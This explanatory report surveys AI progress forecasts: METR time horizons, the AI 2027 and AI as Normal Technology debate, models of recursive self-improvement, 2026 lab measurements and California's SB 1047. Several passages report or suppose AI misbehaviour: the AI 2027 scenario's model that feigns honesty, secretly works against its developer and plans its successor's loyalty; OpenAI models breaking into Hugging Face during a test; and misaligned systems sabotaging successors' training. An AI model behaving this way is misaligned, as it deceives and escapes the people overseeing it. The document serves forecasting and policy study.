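Some forecasters have made numerical predictions before seeing the results. Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had thought that very fast progress in 2025 might mean an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task set, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. Because both had written down numbers, they had to respond to the evidence, and they did so in opposite directions. But the task set then in use could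 not have shown whether Cotra's median was right, because it could not reliably measure horizons as long as 24 hours.

A fairer test would use long tasks from ordinary work. Experts would grade the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. Before anyone ran a model, the organisers would decide what success rate to require and how to treat cheating. This would answer the main complaints about realism and scoring. People who expect fast progress should also be willing to accept the test, since they believe the gains are real.

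Timing three people on each of 100 month-long tasks would take 300 months of skilled work, which at $150 an hour comes to about $7.5 million. By the time they finished, there would be new models to test. This is probably why so few of the long tasks have measured times.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a cheaper alternative that METR has proposed, the *expenditure horizon*. This is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person below that budget and less above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By a very uncertain estimate, people in the contest spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. Because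 the score is a quantity instead of a pass or a fail, a stronger model can't run out of hard tasks in the same way. But this was a single contest with an exact measure of success, so it doesn't help resolve the argument about judgement.

The two sides would also have to agree on what a result would mean. Both might accept a month-long horizon on realistic software work without changing their minds about the danger, as with the question about AI-written phone apps in the 2023 collaboration. A test would be more likely to change those sceptics' minds if it also covered the abilities they said they would take seriously, such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown.

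## Two rival pictures: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

People who expect METR's trend to continue can still disagree about where it leads. Two widely read texts from April 2025 give opposite answers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems go from automating programming to surpassing people at every mental task within a year. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will change society profoundly but over decades, as electricity did.

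Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and a scenario he wrote in 2021 anticipated several later developments, including export controls on AI chips. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. He and Sayash Kapoor had long criticised exaggerated claims about AI.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Its algorithms improve faster and faster as each model helps to build the next:

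| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with programming | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as top human experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the company's research | 10 times |
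| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 times |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI coders in March are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as the company's staff would manage without AI, because experiments still need scarce computing power and the AI is not yet good at deciding which ones to run. In June, algorithms improve ten times as fast, but they account for only about half of ordinary progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which grows no faster than before, so overall progress is about five times as fast as it would be without AI (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5). If OpenBrain keeps racing, superintelligence follows in December.

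AI 2027 dates the start of this sequence by extending METR's time-horizon trend, assuming the trend keeps speeding up, and allowing for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. For each later step, it estimates how long people would need without AI, then shortens that time according to how much the AI would help. For example, a step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes the work ten times faster on average. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

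The AI 2027 team thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, the nine months from March to December would become almost four years. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for superintelligence, but did not think it more likely than not to arrive that year. Such forecasts have a long tail of later dates, so the median is later than 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but also gives critics something definite to check.

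The danger in the scenario comes from training. OpenBrain rewards its models for succeeding at tasks and can check their honesty only where there is a clear right answer, so elsewhere they learn only to appear honest. By September the newest model is secretly working against the company and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds signs of this, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

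### Four stages, each with its own delays

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into four parts that people tend to lump together. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion*, as they use the word, includes the changes in organisations, habits and laws that come as use spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from programming. The language model came first, then the AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps with it. Software tailored closely to each user would come later.

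Delays arise at every stage. A model that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to sell as a product, as developers of self-driving cars discovered. Where mistakes are dangerous, buyers have good reason to adopt AI slowly. "AI as Normal Technology" describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Organisations take even longer to change. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned whole factories around it.

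Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays also slow invention, because developers need to see how their systems fail in real use before they can build better ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis, takes this to mean that each round of progress must wait until the last one is widely deployed. It also raises the objection that an AI that becomes superhuman at coding may pick up general skills, such as planning, and so advance in other areas with little feedback. If so, capability could get far ahead of deployment.

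### Speed, power and control

The fast progress in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, which keeps its best models to itself for months. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how fast the economy and daily life change. Both could be right for a while, since a laboratory could advance rapidly while most offices worked as before. They conflict only because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can get so far ahead by itself, and because Kokotajlo's group expects very capable AI to overcome the usual obstacles to adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that strict speed limits apply to its development.

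AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology also disagree about whether greater intelligence brings greater power. In the AI 2027 scenario it does, because OpenBrain's leaders keep giving the AI more authority. They put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity because it is the best hacker available and they fear Chinese spies. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people gained power through technology while their brains stayed the same. On this view, AI is one more technology that adds to human power, and an AI system has only as much power as people grant it. They expect firms to keep control of AI because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Whether firms would keep control under competitive pressure is an open question, and the answer doesn't depend much on when advanced AI arrives.

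The third difference is over how to control AI. Kokotajlo's group thinks developers must solve alignment before they rely on a superhuman system, because weaker systems and human supervisors will no longer be able to tell whether it is deceiving them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what it needs. Engineers would improve these measures as they gradually deployed AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation. A model asked for a persuasive email may have no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters have to catch the fraud.

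### What each picture recommends

If a company could go from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months, mostly in secret, a government would need to know what companies had built before they released it, and to have a way of stopping them ready in advance. *AI 2027* did not recommend a policy or endorse even its more hopeful ending. The AI Futures Project published its recommendation, *AI 2040*, in 2026. In that scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a verified agreement between the two countries to ban runaway *intelligence explosions*, in which AI improves AI ever faster. Researchers then have a decade to work on alignment. Even this slowdown is far faster than anything Narayanan and Kapoor expect. By the mid-2030s just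 8% of Americans still have paid jobs, and the economy is about twice as large each year as it was the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change to take decades, favour *resilience*, meaning defences throughout society that limit the damage from an attack or accident wherever the AI came from. They resist *nonproliferation*, their term for restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint and fails once somebody leaks or reproduces the restricted model. They do not oppose regulation in general. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, read their argument as opposing early laws on AGI catastrophes, but not laws on deepfakes, lost jobs and other present harms.

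Slow diffusion supports resilience less than it might seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about jobs on slow diffusion, but they keep their argument about misuse separate. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without reorganising a company or satisfying a regulator, while the hospital under attack may have to do both before it can install a better defence. If institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor say, defenders may fall behind. They accept part of this, warning that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may later have to resort to nonproliferation.

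People can also reach the same policy from the opposite view of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, but if so, it is because AI is abnormal. It argues that Western countries cannot safely slow their own defences while their adversaries' attacks improve.

### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven beliefs that members of both groups shared in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything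 people can, faster and more cheaply.

| What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether anyone can build it in a laboratory, without long experience of real use |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real work |
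| 4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | Whether developers will fix such failures within about ten years |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other controls can work on superhuman AI |
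| 7. Current AI should not control critical systems by itself | No dispute stated, but Kokotajlo's group might allow it once AI is proven safe |
| 8. Developers should be transparent and accept independent audits | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether AI research by AI would cause one, or a lack of real-world data would prevent it |

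The second point shows how much of the dispute depends on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade. But they see strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, not something a company could have on its servers before the world noticed. This is partly why they expect it to arrive slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published two months before the joint article, explains why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The list contains measures that make sense both to people who expect strong AGI in 2030 and to people who can't foresee it at all, without taking a middle position on its date.

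Because both groups made similar predictions for the years before 2029, most of what happened in 2025 and 2026 could not prove either of them wrong.

### How AI 2027 has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. The best score on a leading programming benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, where they had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals, where they had predicted a lead of three to nine months.

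The scenario put the takeoff 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would come after 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. Some of this increase may come from no longer counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been disappointing. They also acknowledged two clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, and a survey showed no increase in how important the public considered AI.

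Their median forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The August forecasts were slightly earlier still, but they assume that only technical difficulty slows development. One reader commented that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was now less than two and a half years away. That would put it in early 2029 at the latest, so Kokotajlo may no longer accept the fourth point in the joint article.

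A simple calculation in the August update shows how uncertain these dates are. It starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But a METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same method gives 44 months. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, which gives 13 months.

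None of this yet tests the scenario's most distinctive part, the acceleration in 2027. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, which people with very different expectations can do equally well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) describes a forecasting survey in which participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that a person may expect AI to do well on benchmarks but still think human-level AI is far off, because she doubts that the benchmarks measure progress towards it.

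### How far AI has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor began with figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recent figures also show firms adopting AI gradually. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites Census data showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. At that rate of half a point a month, the share would reach 50% in early 2031.

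That share is a poor measure of how much firms use AI, since a shop with one chatbot subscription counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its operations. Forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Revenue can grow even when few new firms sign up, because existing customers can spend much more, so AI may be spreading slowly to new firms while its use grows quickly at firms that already have it.

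Software development, where AI is strongest, offers some of the best evidence for delays after invention. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. This is presumably because people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users.

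This fits the normal-technology picture well, but it doesn't refute AI 2027. Kokotajlo's group also expects gradual diffusion before strong AGI, and in the scenario OpenBrain's vast workforce of AI coders makes research only four times faster. The two pictures differ over what happens once AI can also do the remaining tasks, and adoption figures from 2026 can't show that.

### The agent incidents of 2026

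Narayanan and Kapoor defended resilience in their reply at the Knight Institute, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The break-in is evidence against their expectation that firms will control AI out of self-interest, because a leading developer failed to contain its own system. It is weaker evidence against the controls they recommend, which may work when a company applies them properly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also found that their own forecast had fallen short. Their scenario had the leading company secure against major criminal hackers and dishonest employees by mid-2026, but in August they judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against current AI agents.

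In a late July interview with 80,000 Hours, after the incident, Kokotajlo still argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away.

According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In a passage quoted in the Asterisk article, he and Kapoor also wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

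## Whether AI that does AI research will make progress accelerate

*AI 2027* depends on AI that improves itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such AI would count against their view. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and its successor could then repeat the step. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

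Most people now call this process *recursive self-improvement*, but they mean different things by it. In a research note, METR (2026) found definitions ranging from any feedback at all to AI that improves itself with no human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when there would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or computing power. Their models suggest that Good was too confident, because even AI that does all AI research may not cause an explosion if improvements become harder to find or some other necessary input runs short.

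### Sudden or gradual change

Good did not say how long an intelligence explosion would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argued about this in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for, and they disagreed about concentration of power as much as about speed. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could cross a threshold and then improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or less. Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which firms develop in parallel and trade with each other. He thought machines might make the whole economy grow much faster, but that no single project was likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

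Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later described the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar debate with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected gradual change. Christiano argued that many developers compete to make AI slightly better, so an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will arrive before one that is excellent at it. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* he had proposed a test. If change is gradual, the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thought the economy might show little sign of what was coming until very late.

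Even "gradual" change is very fast under this definition, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. Gradual change may also be unsafe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### A simple model of the loop

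A short calculation shows why the returns matter. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* be the total research effort put into it so far. Suppose *A* = *R*^*r*, and AI does all the research, so monthly research effort is proportional to *A*.

To double *A*, researchers must multiply the total effort *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI workforce has also become twice as productive. The next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long, which is 2^((1−*r*)/*r*). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two go as follows:

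| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. Progress speeds up only when the research workforce grows quickly enough to make up for it, which happens when *r* is above 1.

The main estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill, who compared historical progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so the data for those subfields don't rule out that progress would slow down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures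 to estimate how fast an explosion might be. Its 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general version of the model, in which each doubling of training efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from an estimate that better algorithms currently double it every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

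That result depends on a generous assumption about how much additional researchers speed up progress. The averages Chan and colleagues use imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast (2^1.40), which is surprising because they also warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, with the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that computing power grew rapidly in the years these estimates cover. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill's method attributes to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true *r* could be higher.

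The starting point also assumes full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's day of work. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. No AI can yet replace a top researcher, and a company that used all this capacity for research would have none left for its customers.

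### Computing power, slow experiments and other limits

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion. If researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at a larger scale, computing power is much less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to settle this.

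Better algorithms may also be useful only with more computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers have a lot of computing power and relatively small ones when they don't. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which further improvements in algorithms achieve nothing until developers get more computing power. They also mention a possible reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to increasing computing power because they knew they would have it, and would have found different ones otherwise.

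Time is another limit. With *r* at 1.2, the doubling times in the simple model shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 110 months (12 ÷ (1 − 0.891)), which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such runaway growth requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training runs can now take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, there could be only four rounds a year, however many AI researchers a company had. Progress could still accelerate if each round brought a bigger improvement than the last, and Ord identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Developers can also improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch.

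Some research tasks may resist automation. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would be only ten times as fast if people did the other 10% at their old pace. Similarly, if two necessary steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the harder step. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to apple-picking robots, in response to observers who say that AI still picks only the low-hanging fruit.

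Progress might also accelerate only in the kinds of work that AI research needs. AI could get rapidly better at optimising code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, without getting much better at biology or management. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The economy might then change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even while scores on a company's internal benchmarks rose quickly.

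### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Most of the evidence about automating research comes from the companies trying to do it. Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude counts as leading a piece of work if it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work met this definition.

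The share of the work that Claude does also doesn't measure the pace of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, because people may give it tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and did not find one. Woodhouse says in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company later acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. That would replace the earlier finding, but the report is second-hand and describes only a possibility.

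OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work and set the priorities. In a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find AI useful enough to spend a lot on, but it doesn't measure how much progress the spending produces.

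There is also some evidence about the quality of the work. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme.

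AI is much weaker at diagnosing faults. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies' own reports show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A company could therefore hand most of a project to AI and still have to wait for people to fix the hardest faults.

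### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so each doubling of efficiency has needed a doubling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that is 4.5 points better must at least double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort for each point.

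They compare this threshold with an estimate by Anthropic's engineers that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since its first coding agent came out in early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but seems to be getting stronger.

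They call the calculation rough, and its result is easy to reverse. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Putting these into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives quite different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

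If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% would already be enough, but 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also takes computing power, so making engineers faster does not speed up the whole effort by the same factor. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point, below every threshold in the table. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the engineers' productivity had doubled over just the last four points, it would have risen by 19% a point, above every threshold.

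In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply a factor of less than two. Much of this difference could come from how far each trusts reports of productivity. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's estimate would correspond to engineers becoming about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress overall. He says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

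Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from late 2026, summarises the arguments that followed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but does not rule one out. Ho and Whitfill's estimates also imply that ideas are getting harder to find, but *r* can still be above 1 if the research workforce grows fast enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving very hard problems.

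The most important reply came from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal progress. According to Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This contradicts, at least for Anthropic, Naam's claim that no acceleration was visible. But METR used a private index and unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check the result. The 80% also refers only to the increase in pace, not to all progress, and an acceleration caused by AI can still fade.

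Even so, METR's report changed some forecasts. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the AI Futures Project updated its timelines, and Christiano said AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to a few points on a graph and should have changed their minds months earlier, based on the companies' own statements.

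### Acting before the evidence is decisive

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026 (Olson, 2026, *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*). They cite Cunningham and colleagues and agree that AI has probably not yet reached the threshold. But they want governments to prepare urgently, because an explosion could leave too little time to write rules once it starts.

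By their own figures, if each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, the first three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. A government that waited for all three before accepting that progress was accelerating would have used up 10.5 of the 17 months before progress became ten times as fast. It would have less than seven months left to pass a law, hire inspectors and negotiate with other countries. It might have even less, because measurements are noisy and a run of good results can look like acceleration.

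Of the disputes about pace, this one matters most for policy. If one researcher expects human-level AI in 2032 and another in 2040, they can watch the same benchmarks for several years and adjust their forecasts. Researchers who disagree about whether *r* is 0.9 or 1.4 may see nearly the same evidence until AI does most of the research. By then, the people who would normally notice and correct faults may have little part in the work. Chan and colleagues fear that misaligned systems could sabotage the training of their successors, and that a state or company could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that fully self-improving AI might increase the risk of people losing control.

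Preparing has drawbacks too. If the feedback never becomes self-sustaining, strict limits on automated research would delay medicines and other benefits when there was no explosion to prevent. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, doubts that the question deserves so much attention, because he expects ordinary progress to make AI strongly superhuman in most respects anyway. If he is right, many of the same safeguards would be needed even without an explosion, but there would be more time to build them.

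Chan and colleagues' first proposal depends least on who is right. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much the same data, and Naam also says better data are needed. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams had already agreed in a joint article that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

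Chan and colleagues would go further for the most advanced companies, perhaps adding independent tests before a company uses a new model internally. They also want governments to develop ways to limit automated research and to write emergency plans that they could use if the evidence became stronger. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so an acceleration could be well under way before the public saw any of the models responsible. Existing reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

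## California's SB 1047: researchers on opposite sides of a bill

California's current reporting law is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. AI researchers who took a side on SB 1047 were judging a specific legal text instead of a forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so a lack of technical knowledge can hardly explain their disagreement.

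### What the bill required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered companies that further trained such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending over $10 million.

The bill concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if an AI system caused it with little human supervision, by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

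A developer had four main duties:

- **Before training,** it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan that explained how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish the plan, with sensitive passages removed.
- **Before releasing the model,** it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
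- **Every year from 2026,** it had to hire an independent auditor and publish an edited version of the audit report.
- **After a safety incident,** it had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general.

The pre-release duties also applied to a company that used a model internally for anything beyond training and evaluating it. The safety plan had to address whether the model could help create another dangerous model. The bill would therefore have covered some of the automated AI research that Chan and colleagues worried about two years later.

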